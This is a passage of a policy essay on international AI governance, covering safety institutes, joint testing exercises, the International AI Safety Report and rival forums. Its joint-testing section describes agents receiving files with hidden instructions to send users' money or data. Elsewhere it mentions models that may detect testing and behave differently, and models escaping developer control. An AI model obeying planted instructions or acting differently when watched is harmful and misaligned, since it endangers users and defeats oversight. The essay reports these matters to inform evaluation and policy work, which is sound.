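The British government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name in February 2025. In June the Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Rachovitsa argues that both bodies now deal only with security risks, meaning attacks by outsiders and malicious use, and neglect the unintended harm AI can do to people and societies.

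There is good evidence that the British and American institutes dropped some subjects. The British institute's public material replaced "societal impacts" with "societal resilience" and no longer mentioned unequal outcomes. A former technology secretary questioned whether the institute's staff should study bias, discrimination or freedom of expression. In the United States, NIST told scientists working with its AI safety institute to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them.

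Britain's institute still works on more than security. It lists research on whether models behave as intended, whether people can control those that do not, and how AI might manipulate its users. In 2025 it published a study showing that chatbots can change people's political opinions. A model that escapes its developer's control is a different problem from an attack by a malicious outsider, so the institute has kept a large part of what most researchers mean by safety, though it has cut back more on its work on discrimination.

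The American centre has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). President Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

The changes in the centre's management matter more than its name. The Commerce Department hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in. The centre also stopped publishing its assessments of AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House.

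Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and attention. Both could happen, but foreign governments cannot learn much from a centre that does not publish, however much influence it has in Washington.

### Testing the tests

Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. Neither China nor India belongs to it. Members ran their first joint test that month and a second in February 2025. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes the second test, which examined how well safeguards work in languages such as Farsi, Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu.

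The third test, in 2025, was the largest and covered AI agents, which can plan and use software tools as well as answer questions. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led on cyberattacks. The participants mainly wanted to learn how to test agents properly, so they did not name the models.

In *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the testers collected about 160 tasks, half on fraud and half on leaks, and translated them from English into eight other languages. Some were openly harmful requests, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless requests, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money or private data to a stranger. A third group was vague or less obviously risky, such as a request to post some tweets, one of which contained a password. The tools were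 simulated, so no real money or data could be lost.

Two models did the tasks and two others judged them. People who spoke the languages then checked the judges' work.

The agents passed about 40% of the tasks in English. The best result in any language was about 57% for one model and 35% for the other, whereas models in the earlier test of ordinary conversation had reached about 99%. A failure did not necessarily mean dangerous behaviour, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task, and on the vague tasks it could fail by not managing to use the tools. The scores did not separate these cases, which is one reason the participants recommended going beyond pass and fail.

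The judges were unreliable too. One disagreed with the human reviewers in about 23% of cases and the other in about 28%, and in most languages they were too lenient. If human reviewers would pass an agent on 40% of tasks and a judge disagrees on 23%, always in the agent's favour, it will report a pass rate of 63%. An institute that relied on such a judge to save money could declare an agent much safer than it is.

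For the cyber tests, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two openly available models on the same problems with varying settings. One model got worse as the testers increased the randomness of its output, while the other hardly changed. Doubling the amount of text the agents could process produced almost no extra successes. The testers found faults in the test environment on 13–40% of the tasks the agents failed, so the environment may have caused some of the failures, according to the AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise*.

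These are modest findings from small samples, but they are useful to governments comparing results. If Britain calls a model capable of an attack and Japan does not, both governments need to know whether they tested it in the same way. The exercise also shows that the best-funded institute does not have to do everything. Kenya wrote new fraud tasks, and several countries supplied language skills that Britain might otherwise have had to buy.

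### The network after the Americans drew back

The United States did not take part in the second or third joint tests. According to Rachovitsa, it and Britain also proposed renaming the network, but the other members refused. Those members gave way in December 2025 at a meeting in San Diego, where the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator, as announced in the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

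The United States was still a member. Its centre hosted the San Diego meeting, and NIST (2026) said afterwards that it would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. The guidance that members completed in Seoul in July 2026 builds on a NIST document about benchmark tests, so the United States has influenced the common methods without taking part in most of the joint tests.

That guidance is mainly for independent evaluators outside government. The members next need to agree on more guidance, particularly for agents. Smaller groups are also working separately. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) describes how the South Korean and Singaporean institutes jointly tested whether agents leak data during everyday office tasks.

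At the end of 2026 the network is a working group of testers with no authority over companies or its own members. Its narrower name suits what it does. It has made progress in measuring models' abilities, but its members have not agreed what a government should do when a measurement is alarming.

### A scientific report that began in London

The *International AI Safety Report* is the best example of intellectual leadership by the British government. Sunak's government proposed it, the governments at Bletchley commissioned it, and the British department that runs the institute provides operational support. About 100 experts worked under Bengio on the first full edition, published in January 2025. Representatives of the UN, the EU, the OECD and 30 countries, including the United States and China, advised them.

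The report divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions such as bias or loss of control, and broader effects on society such as job losses. The experts decide its content, whereas governments approve the summaries of the UN's climate reports line by line. Expert control makes the AI report quicker to write and harder for a government to weaken, but governments can also more easily ignore findings they did not approve.

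Evidence that people use the report is mostly indirect. For example, the July 2026 specialists thought it had helped forums agree on the risks. Bengio also helped lead the drafting of the safety part of the EU's code of practice, so at least one person carried the same ideas into a text that regulators use. The UN has since created its own scientific panel, which could mean governments liked the British model or that many wanted a version Britain did not run.

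The report has clearly got experts chosen by rival governments to comment on the same draft. There is no example here of a government changing a law because of it, but that is weak evidence against the report, since scientific reviews rarely have such a visible effect and this one makes no policy recommendations.

### Seventeen days without access

On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the British institute until the American government had tested them. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model. An American official said the government wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before partners received the models (Stan 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

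The administration reversed the decision in October, according to a Telegraph report covered by The Straits Times in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The 17-day interruption showed that Britain depends on the American government as well as on the companies' goodwill. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Washington was already deciding that summer which companies could use new frontier models.

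A British law could reduce the dependence on companies' goodwill by making testing a condition of sale in Britain, but it would do less about American restrictions. If the American government forbade a company to share a model for testing, the company could obey both governments only by staying out of the British market. Britain would then lose a useful product, as the EU would if it banned one, and Britain has less bargaining power because its market is smaller than the EU's.

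The institute may also have a reason to criticise companies gently, because it needs them to keep inviting it back. It has broken the safeguards of every leading model, which suggests that its testing hasn't been lenient, but outsiders cannot see what it chose not to publish.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, reply that the institute has much to offer besides early access. Its free testing software, Inspect, is already used by several other national institutes, including the American one, and Washington cannot withdraw it. They also think Britain could be an honest broker on subjects such as verification, because it is not one of the two AI superpowers.

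The argument about software is convincing, but I am less sure that Britain can be an honest broker. CSIS doubted in 2023 that Britain would differ enough from the United States to be an independent arbiter, and the events of September 2026 support that doubt. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also want the institute to help British testing firms grow, and they expect Inspect to give them an advantage. That may be sensible industrial policy, but it will give other countries more reason to ask whether a method is the best one or just the one British firms know.

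### Who pays and who sees the results

One British department funds the institute, supports the scientific report and, through the institute, coordinates the network. A government that lost interest could weaken all three in a single budget. The American centre lost its leadership and stopped publishing within a few months, although nobody abolished it.

The British institute has long-term funding commitments, but a later government can break them. The network is better protected by what other countries can already do without Britain. They can keep using and improving Inspect, and Singapore has shown that it can lead a large joint test. They could not easily replace the British staff or their access to unreleased models, so the network would probably survive a British withdrawal, but it would be much weaker.

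The institute's ties to the security services raise a different objection. It works closely with Britain's national security agencies, and its interim director, who served until this year, came from GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. It shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies. Countries excluded from this sharing may get the software and the published papers but not the findings that worry the British most.

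Some secrecy is unavoidable, because a paper explaining how to get anthrax instructions from a chatbot would help people who want to make weapons. According to AISI, Canada's institute has proposed publishing the purpose and method of a test and withholding only details that would enable misuse or spoil later tests. This rule is reasonable, and it would let other governments judge whether a test was sound without repeating it.

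Security priorities also affect which questions an institute studies. An institute that reports to ministers worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons will spend less on testing whether a model gives bad advice in Kiswahili. Copies of the institute are useful here because they differ from the original. The Singapore-led test, which Kenya helped to write, covered fraud and data leaks in nine languages. These subjects matter to ordinary users in countries without a frontier developer.

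## What makes a champion effective

To be effective, a national champion must get others to agree to its proposals and act on them, and those actions must reduce the risk from AI. A champion can run a good testing institute or host a well-attended summit without making AI any safer.

### From signatures to lower risk

It is easy to count signatures, but finding out whether the signatories act takes more work. METR was able to do this after the Seoul summit because the companies had promised to publish their safety frameworks. It is much harder to tell whether the risk falls, since nobody has a reliable measure of it and it may fall for unrelated reasons.

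How much a champion's rule reduces a risk depends on how much of the risk comes from developers it covers, how many of them comply, and how well the rule works. Suppose the developers covered by the rule account for 60% of some risk, those responsible for 80% of that share comply, and the rule halves the risk from each one that does. Total risk then falls by 24% (0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5). Signatures from fifty more governments would not change that figure if none of them had a developer. If the rule removes only a tenth of each complying developer's risk, the total falls by less than 5%, and even perfect compliance by every developer in the world would cut it by only 10%. These figures are too generous for weakest-link problems, where one developer outside the agreement can cause the whole disaster.

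Against the most serious risks, the main weakness may be the safeguards themselves. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a letter of 29 November to the prime minister from Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, the director and research director of Britain's AI Security Institute. They knew of no method for ensuring that a model consistently does what its developers intend, and saw no reliable evidence that current techniques could make more capable systems safe. A champion could therefore persuade every developer to adopt the best existing safeguards and still leave much of the danger. This is a reason to favour rules that help people learn, such as incident reporting, over rules that lock in today's tests.

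### Five conditions and their signs

No established theory explains why some champions of AI governance succeed, but the cases so far suggest five conditions that help. Outsiders can look for a sign of each condition before the outcome is clear.

| Condition | Observable sign |
|---|---|
| Capability that others need | Other governments ask for the champion's help or use its tools without pressure |
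| Practice at home that matches the message | The champion's own companies or agencies already bear the duty it proposes |
| Trust from rival camps | Governments that distrust each other both give the champion something of value, such as data or access |
| Staying power across governments | Budgets, staff and promises survive a change of leader |
| Readiness to hand the work to a shared body | The body can run and change the work without the champion's consent |

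Some signs that a champion is effective are easy to fake. In spring 2026, after the British institute had tested Anthropic's Mythos model, Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said many countries were extremely interested in learning from it, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*. As a minister, she had an incentive to say this. Other national institutes' use of the British testing software is stronger evidence, because they chose it over alternatives.

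A champion does not need to meet all five conditions. Canada, for example, secured its landmine treaty without the great powers' trust. A champion of rules for frontier models has fewer ways to succeed without meeting the third condition.

### Britain under three prime ministers

Britain is a good test of staying power because three prime ministers from two parties have run its AI policy since 2023.

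Britain's record on AI legislation is poor. Rishi Sunak's government published a white paper in March 2023 that left AI to existing regulators, and that autumn Sunak said he would not rush to regulate. In 2024 Keir Starmer's Labour Party won an election after promising binding rules for the few companies building the most powerful models. The King's Speech that July, which set out the new government's planned laws, repeated the aim in vaguer terms, but no bill followed.

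In May 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told the House of Commons that the government relied on the institute, on a growing industry of AI testing firms, and on regulation "at the point of use", which applies more to the hospital or bank that uses a model than to the company that built it. According to Westminster Brief, an MP asked him whether voluntary commitments were enough against dangers that some scientists compare with nuclear weapons.

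Andy Burnham replaced Starmer in July 2026. On 30 November he told a committee of senior MPs that international agreement on common principles should come before a British AI law, and his government has set no timetable for legislation, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). In September, Parliament's human rights committee had asked for a comprehensive law, and ministers answered by pointing to the regulators Britain already has.

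Burnham has a reasonable case for waiting. Most of the companies concerned are American, and a British law might make them less willing to let the institute test their models. But any government can say it will act once the others have, which is how the ten states in the earlier example ended up with nothing. Britain would be more persuasive in asking other countries to require incident reporting if it already required this of its own AI developers. Its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would make essential services and data centres report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours, but Burnham accepts that the bill does not fully deal with AI.

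Starmer's government also changed its message abroad. In February 2025, it refused to sign the Paris summit statement and, within days, replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name. Rachovitsa reads both moves as alignment with the Trump administration. A ministerial statement later that month was more mixed (reproduced in Parallel Parliament, 2025). The minister said the institute would share its research with Britain's allies, which offered little to anyone else, but also warned that models themselves could become dangerous, even without malicious users.

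Not all of Britain's followers accepted the security turn. The director of South Korea's institute responded that "safety risks don't suddenly disappear".

The organisations have lasted much better than the promises. The institute and the scientific report survived both changes of prime minister. Burnham's government says its latest budget included £500 million for frontier AI testing, cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million it had already set aside. It has not said how much of this the institute will get.

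Burnham is also moving the institute from the science department to the prime minister's office, as announced in the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*. The institute's warnings should reach him faster. But the move ties the institute more closely to one politician, and his successor may want to replace whatever he championed.

HUDERIA, a less famous British effort, may be safer because Britain does not own it. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, designed it as a method for assessing how an AI system could affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe adopted the method, so a British government that loses interest cannot withdraw it.

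### American pressure on Burnham's agenda

Burnham based his claim to leadership on being trusted by several sides. In September 2026 he told reporters that Britain could be an "honest broker" because of its relations with the EU, the United States and China and the institute's expertise (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). Events before and after this made the claim hard to believe.

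In June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign access to two of its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Starmer's government spent a weekend lobbying for an exemption, but a source close to Trump said there was "zero chance" of one (Stan, 2026, *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption*). In July, days before Burnham took office, British diplomats tried to reassure Trump officials that he would not target American technology firms (PoliticsHome, 2026, *UK Diplomats Sought To Reassure US Over Tech Policy*). Writing for the Carnegie Endowment that week, Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) expected him to have trouble balancing his domestic priorities with a harsher world.

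The United States chaired the G20 in 2026, with Britain due to take over for 2027. In early September, a White House official said the United States would press G20 members not to set up new bodies to oversee AI (Stan 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*).

On 22 September Burnham met Trump in New York and planned to tell him that Britain would take a measured approach. That day Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later news broke of the White House request that interrupted the British institute's access to new models for 17 days. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had withheld a model from the institute. An American official told Politico that the administration made the request "because they're American companies".

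Burnham's main proposal is the Manchester Compact, which he wants G20 leaders to accept at their summit in November 2027. It would commit them to keeping people able to intervene when AI goes wrong, to disclosure of risks and incidents, and to independent safety checks. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) lists the fourth commitment as safeguards against misuse, while Business Quarter describes it as steering AI towards beneficial uses.

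Neither list includes a new international body, although the Finnish-Norwegian call had asked UN members to explore one. Burnham may have left it out to satisfy Washington, or he may prefer to use existing bodies. Either way, the omission removes one American objection. Others remain. The Greek news site Enikos, summarising a Politico report on 4 December, said the plan had to overcome American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight schedule.

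By early December, the Compact had not reached even the first step, because no other government had agreed to it. Burnham has something to offer other governments. The institute will publish technical proposals before the G20 meets in Miami, and he has promised to share its expertise with other countries and to help developers get their models evaluated. He also conceded that governments might need to start using the safeguards before the 2027 summit. If Britain started using them before then, it would meet the second condition as well.

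### Japan hands over the Hiroshima process

Japan has done better than Britain at starting work that can continue without its leadership. Its prime minister, Fumio Kishida, chaired the G7 in 2023 and used the May summit in Hiroshima to start talks on generative AI. In October the G7 published eleven guiding principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI systems. The code's recommendations include testing for risks before and after release, sharing information about incidents, protecting models from theft and helping people recognise AI-made content.

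A country chairs the G7 for only a year, so someone had to keep the Hiroshima AI Process going after Japan's term ended. In May 2024 Kishida launched a "Friends Group", initially of 49 countries and regions, through which countries outside the G7 could support the process. Italy chaired the G7 that year, and the group worked with the OECD on a way to monitor how organizations apply the process's code of conduct. The OECD opened the reporting scheme in February 2025, four months after Kishida left office.

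Developers that take part answer the same questionnaire on subjects such as finding risks, securing models, handling incidents and marking AI-made content, and the OECD publishes their answers. Twenty organisations, none of them Chinese developers, reported in the first round in 2025. They included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Japanese companies such as Fujitsu, NEC and NTT, and several much smaller organisations.

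The reports showed that competitors would publicly answer the same questions, so that customers and regulators could compare them. Large technology companies tended to describe more advanced ways of testing for risks. Tools for marking AI-made content were much less common, and it was mostly the large companies that had them.

The OECD does not inspect the companies that report under the Hiroshima process or grade their answers, so a report shows only what a company is willing to say about itself. Rachovitsa notes that many of these companies had already made promises at the Seoul summit. For them, the scheme may have led to more paperwork than new precautions. The process has got others to sign and some of them to disclose, but there is no good evidence yet that it has lowered any risk.

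The Hiroshima code of conduct compares well with the thresholds for severe risk that ministers promised in Seoul, which no organisation was responsible for finishing. Japan has changed prime minister twice since the code appeared, and neither change required companies to stop reporting or the OECD to find a new sponsor.

Japan gained this durability by accepting a narrower reach. China belongs to neither the G7 nor the OECD, so its leaders have little reason to adopt a code they did not help write. The OECD also works by consensus, so Japan could not easily make the reports compulsory or add inspections.

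### Canada and Singapore as brokers

A broker carries proposals between governments that distrust each other and helps them find terms both can accept, so it needs their trust more than it needs size.

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called for governments to coordinate their oversight of AI at the November 2026 summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) in Shenzhen. APEC is a convenient place for such a call because the United States and China are both members. Carney made the call on 18 November, the day after he met President Xi Jinping. He warned of risks to the economy, biosecurity, democracy and human dignity (Euronews, *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an ‘enormous risk’*, 2026).

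Carney suggested starting with ways to monitor AI and share lessons from incidents. These are sensible first subjects because a government can explain how a model escaped from a test without revealing how to build the model. It would still have to admit an embarrassing failure to a rival, which governments rarely do unless others promise to do the same.

Canada's official account of Carney's meeting with Xi in Shenzhen recorded an agreement to cooperate more on global AI governance, but no organisation to carry it out and no timetable, according to EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026). Press reports of Carney's proposals did not identify who would organise the work or how countries would join. Chen Xu, the Chinese official who chaired APEC's preparatory meetings, had already announced an "important consensus" on AI, according to AsiaOne's *APEC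 focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* (2026). The consensus he described concerned safe deployment and responsible use, which are easier to agree on than monitoring.

Canada has some of what a broker needs. Carney has improved relations with Beijing, his government signed the Paris Call alongside Anthropic and OpenAI the week before Shenzhen, and the country is home to Bengio. But Canada's AI bill died in Parliament, and its safety institute has a small budget. Better relations with China may also reduce Washington's trust in Canada, particularly since Carney is trying to make his country less dependent on the United States.

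Singapore has chosen more modest tasks and finished more of them. In April 2025 it brought together researchers from American and Chinese institutions, several other countries and leading AI companies. The resulting *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* set out shared research questions about assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling them once they are in use. Because the participants were researchers, they could agree on what to study without committing their governments to anything.

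Singapore has also made it easier for companies to work with more than one country's AI rules. In 2023 its media regulator and the American standards agency NIST published a "crosswalk", a document that matches the items in Singapore's AI testing framework with those in NIST's. A company that has done the work for one framework can see how much of the other it has covered. A crosswalk lets two governments keep their own rules while sparing companies some duplicated effort.

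Singapore has mostly succeeded as a broker on subjects where governments give up little by agreeing. It has not persuaded Washington and Beijing to accept the same limit on a model, and there is no sign that either would accept such a proposal from Singapore just because it is neutral.

### Can middle powers certify what great powers cannot verify?

*Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) gives countries like Singapore a much larger role. Its argument starts from the difficulty of understanding modern AI. Even a complete copy of a model may not reveal why it produced a particular answer. In one well-known experiment, an image classifier mistook huskies for wolves when there was snow in the background. Researchers have methods for explaining such decisions afterwards, but two methods can give contradictory explanations of the same output.

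Tran concludes that governments will rely less on explanations of a model and more on procedures such as audits, certificates and required disclosures. Regulators already handle drugs that nobody fully understands this way, through clinical trials, phased approval and monitoring after a drug goes on sale. People can trust the result if they trust the process and those who run it.

The United States and China cannot credibly check each other's AI capabilities or promises, and each would suspect the other's inspectors of spying. Tran thinks this creates an opening for "technological swing states", middle powers with enough technical skill to judge AI systems and enough ties to both countries to be acceptable to them. The main examples are South Korea, Singapore and India. These states could certify that a system meets an agreed standard, mediate disputes and translate between national rules.

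Tran describes three strategies that such states use:

- *Delay and hedging* means postponing a choice between the American and Chinese camps, because a wrong choice could lock a country into the losing technology.
- *Selective alignment* means siding with one camp on some subjects and not on others.
- *Normative intermediation* means finding common ground between competing sets of rules.

Only the third clearly counts as championing. A state that hedges keeps its influence by not committing itself, while a champion must commit to a proposal before others accept it. Singapore can do both by hedging on whose technology to buy and taking a clear position on how to test it. This becomes harder if Washington or Beijing makes access to its models conditional on loyalty.

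The comparison with medicine is also weaker than it looks. A drug regulator can keep a company's product off the market until the trial results arrive, but a Singaporean inspector cannot block an American model that a company uses in California. Unlike pills, AI models sometimes detect that they are being tested and may behave differently as a result. An inspector from a neutral country has as much trouble understanding a model as anyone else, so neutrality makes a certificate more believable without improving the test behind it.

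Middle powers could still certify simpler facts. An inspector can check whether a company ran the tests it promised, whether an independent team took part, or whether a data centre contains the number of chips its owner declared. These checks would make it harder for either side to break an agreement unnoticed, though they would not prove that a model is safe. The two great powers opened direct talks on AI in September 2026, which might eventually lead to an agreement that inspectors could verify.

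### What leverage do countries without frontier developers have?

Sceptics think middle powers are claiming a role no one has offered them. A country without a frontier developer cannot slow AI down by holding back its own development, and it has no model to offer in return for concessions. Britain's experience in 2026 is good evidence for this view. Britain is a close American ally with the world's best-funded government testing institute, but it could not get an exemption from the June order, and smaller countries could expect to have less influence.

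The usual reply is that these countries control other things that developers need, especially markets, parts of the chip supply chain and talented people.

The market is the most useful of these for making rules, as the EU's AI Act shows. Japan, South Korea, Britain and Canada would have more influence if they asked for the same test as the EU, because a company could leave one of those markets more easily than all of them. Carrying out a joint threat to exclude a model would still be costly.

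The chip supply chain looks more powerful. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of those chips, South Korean companies make much of the specialised memory used with them, and Japanese companies supply essential chemicals and equipment. If the four governments involved acted together, they could halt the growth of frontier AI.

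The Netherlands and Taiwan would find it hard to threaten to withhold chip technology because both depend on the United States. The Netherlands has never allowed ASML to sell its most advanced machines to China, largely because the United States asked it not to. Washington had leverage because ASML needs American components and the Netherlands relies on American military protection. Taiwan relies on that protection even more. A government is unlikely to cut off its main military ally over a testing rule, though it might quietly ask for inspection rights in return for cooperating on export controls.

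AI talent gives a country some expertise but little control. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and Canadian universities trained many of the people who built modern AI. But researchers can leave for California, and trying to stop them would mostly make them want to leave sooner. Governments can hire some of them to test models, as Britain did.

No middle power is likely to force a rule on a frontier developer by itself. A group of middle powers with a large joint market could probably obtain testing and disclosure from companies that want to sell there, but it could not stop either great power from building a dangerous model in secret.

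### Conditions that conflict

Britain's main problem is that the conditions for getting access to models conflict with the conditions for being neutral. The institute sees American models early because American companies and officials trust it, partly because Britain is an ally. Suppose it finds that an unreleased American model can break into a kind of computer network that Chinese hospitals also use. If it tells the Chinese government, it may lose access to future American models, but if it tells only the American government, Chinese officials will be right not to regard it as neutral.

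Singapore is easier for both sides to accept, but companies have given it less access to unreleased models. A certifier needs such access, as well as trust, to be useful.

A champion's readiness to hand over can also conflict with its capability. The institute shares its methods through the international testing network and bilateral agreements, such as the one described in *UK and Australia pact on fast moving AI security risks*, a release from Britain's science department, DSIT. A bilateral agreement can protect secrets, but it keeps Britain at the centre. A shared body would be more durable and more widely trusted, but companies would be reluctant to show it an unreleased model if the staff of ten governments could see the results. Politicians may also lose interest in paying for the work once another organisation gets the credit.

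Governments can ease these conflicts by dividing the work. Britain could keep testing models early, Singapore could look for terms that China and the United States both accept, and the OECD could publish what companies disclose. Britain would then not need to appear neutral, and Singapore would not need an institute as large as Britain's. Someone would have to make sure the three efforts used compatible definitions and tests, which is difficult when each has its own members and sponsor.

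## Fragmentation: when several champions build separate forums and rules

Governance of a subject is fragmented when it is split among bodies or rules with different members, aims or requirements. Dividing the work among Britain, Singapore and the OECD would help only if their definitions and tests were compatible, and champions who work separately often produce incompatible ones.

Forums sometimes have different members, as when the G7 agreed its code for AI developers without China. Governments also sometimes set different requirements, so that one requires a report of a fatal accident within ten days and another within fifteen. Sometimes they define terms differently, so that a theft counts as an "incident" under EU rules but not under California's. Mismatched definitions attract the least attention, but they can do a lot of damage, because governments may think they have agreed on a rule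 and then collect figures that nobody can compare.

In 2009 the political scientist Frank Biermann and colleagues, who were studying environmental treaties, distinguished three kinds of fragmentation by how well the parts of a system work together. In synergistic fragmentation, nearly every country belongs to a central institution and the other arrangements fit within it. In cooperative fragmentation, institutions with different members are loosely linked and avoid open conflict. In conflictive fragmentation, rival groups of countries support contradictory rules.

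The UN's scientific panel on AI and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance are a modest example of synergy. The same 193 governments created both, and the panel must present its report at each Dialogue, though neither body makes rules. The OECD, which has far fewer members than the UN, has a cooperative relationship with the Dialogue. It sent the Dialogue a submission on making different countries' approaches compatible (OECD 2026). The dispute over a new international institution is closer to conflict. In September 2026, the Finnish-Norwegian call asked UN members to explore creating one, while the United States was urging G20 members not to set up new bodies to oversee AI.

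### Why champions build their own

Suppose two champions, A and B, have each started a forum. If everyone uses A's forum, A gains 10 and B gains 7, because the rules suit A a little better. If everyone uses B's, the gains are reversed. If both forums continue, each champion gains 6. B should join A's forum, since 7 is more than 6.

But running a forum also brings prestige. If that prestige is worth 2, B gets 8 by keeping its own forum, so it doesn't join A's. A reasons the same way. Together they get 16, when a single forum would have given them 19.

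A could win B over by making it co-host if B valued the shared prestige at more than 1. Britain shared the Seoul summit with South Korea, and France shared the Paris summit with India. This kept the summits in one series, but the agenda grew to suit each new partner.

Having several forums also lets governments choose the one that suits them, a practice known as forum shopping. The United States voted against appointing the members of the UN panel but gathered 34 other countries behind its own joint statement on AI and growth. Other governments join many groups at once. Kazakhstan entered the American-led Pax Silica in June 2026, signed the agreement for China's new AI organisation in July and backed the Finnish-Norwegian call in September. Such overlaps are mildly reassuring because they suggest that the groups are not yet closed blocs, but they also show that signing requires little of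 a government.

Some of the duplication happens within the UN itself, so placing forums in a single organisation does not guarantee coordination. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, held an "AI Governance Dialogue" in Geneva in July 2025, summarised in Al Mesmar and Bouverot's *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement* (2025). The UN held its own dialogue, with an almost identical name, in the same city a year later. According to a transcript of the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, a UNESCO official reported at that meeting that 66 UN bodies were running 623 projects to build countries' AI skills and institutions, and that only 87 of these (14%) involved more than one body.

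### Five weeks in the summer of 2026

Between 15 June and 20 July 2026, governments discussed AI at large meetings in Évian, Washington, Geneva and Shanghai. Attendance figures need some care. All 193 UN members could take part in the Global Dialogue, but 163 sent delegations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, puts the number at nearly 170. The total for the AI for Good summit in the ITU's *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026) includes people who came for a separate forum on digital development. For the World AI Conference, the Shanghai government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) counts countries and international organisations together.

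| Meeting | Who attended | What it produced | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7, Évian, 15–17 June | G7 leaders, five partner countries, AI executives | Nine declarations, including one on children's safety online | Tanner and colleagues |
| Pax Silica, Washington, 25–26 June | The United States, its partners and more than 12 affiliate countries | Ten new members; a statement on AI and growth | Tanner and colleagues |
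| UN Global Dialogue, Geneva, 6–7 July | 163 delegations; more than 3,000 people | A summary by the two chairs | CADE |
| AI for Good, Geneva, 7–10 July | Over 12,000 people from 177 countries, with the parallel forum | First meeting of a commission of leaders and executives; a group to study AI agents | ITU |
| World AI Conference, Shanghai, 17–20 July | Officials from 102 countries and international organisations; over 1,100 companies | 29 founding members for China's organisation; 32 investment projects | Shanghai government |

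The UN Dialogue had the widest membership but decided the least. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four points on which the chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, found broad agreement among delegations: AI's promise for development, the need to narrow gaps in computing power and skills, the protection of human rights and children, and the need for cooperation. Hardly any government would dispute these points in public.

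The delegations' own statements differed more. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI rules to be based on international human rights law, while EJIL: Talk! found no reference to human rights in the statements of Japan, Türkiye or the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries. Tanner and colleagues report that in the consultations beforehand, governments ranked building countries' AI capacity first, whereas most other participants put safety first. A single forum lets governments learn about such disagreements, though it cannot remove them.

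The summer's meetings overlapped most on protecting children. G7 leaders called for AI systems suited to users' ages, the UN secretary-general proposed a child safety pledge, and the Dialogue's chairs made the subject one of their main themes. Three similar appeals in a month may have been wasteful, but they did not contradict one another. A separate problem was neglect, as the G7 leaders' texts in June did not mention the Hiroshima process reporting scheme, which the G7 had updated in May.

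### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) gives the panel 40 experts, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, none may work for the UN, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. They review existing research and publish one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year. The mandates of both the panel and the Dialogue exclude military AI.

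The UN General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against, according to the United Nations. An American diplomat called the panel "a significant overreach of the U.N.'s mandate", Newsday reported, but American allies in Europe and Asia voted for the appointments.

Yoshua Bengio co-chairs the UN panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. He also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, another global review of AI science. The duplication does little harm, and the UN panel also looks at useful applications of AI, for example in education and agriculture. But agreement between the two reviews is weaker confirmation than it looks, because they share a chair and draw on much of the same research.

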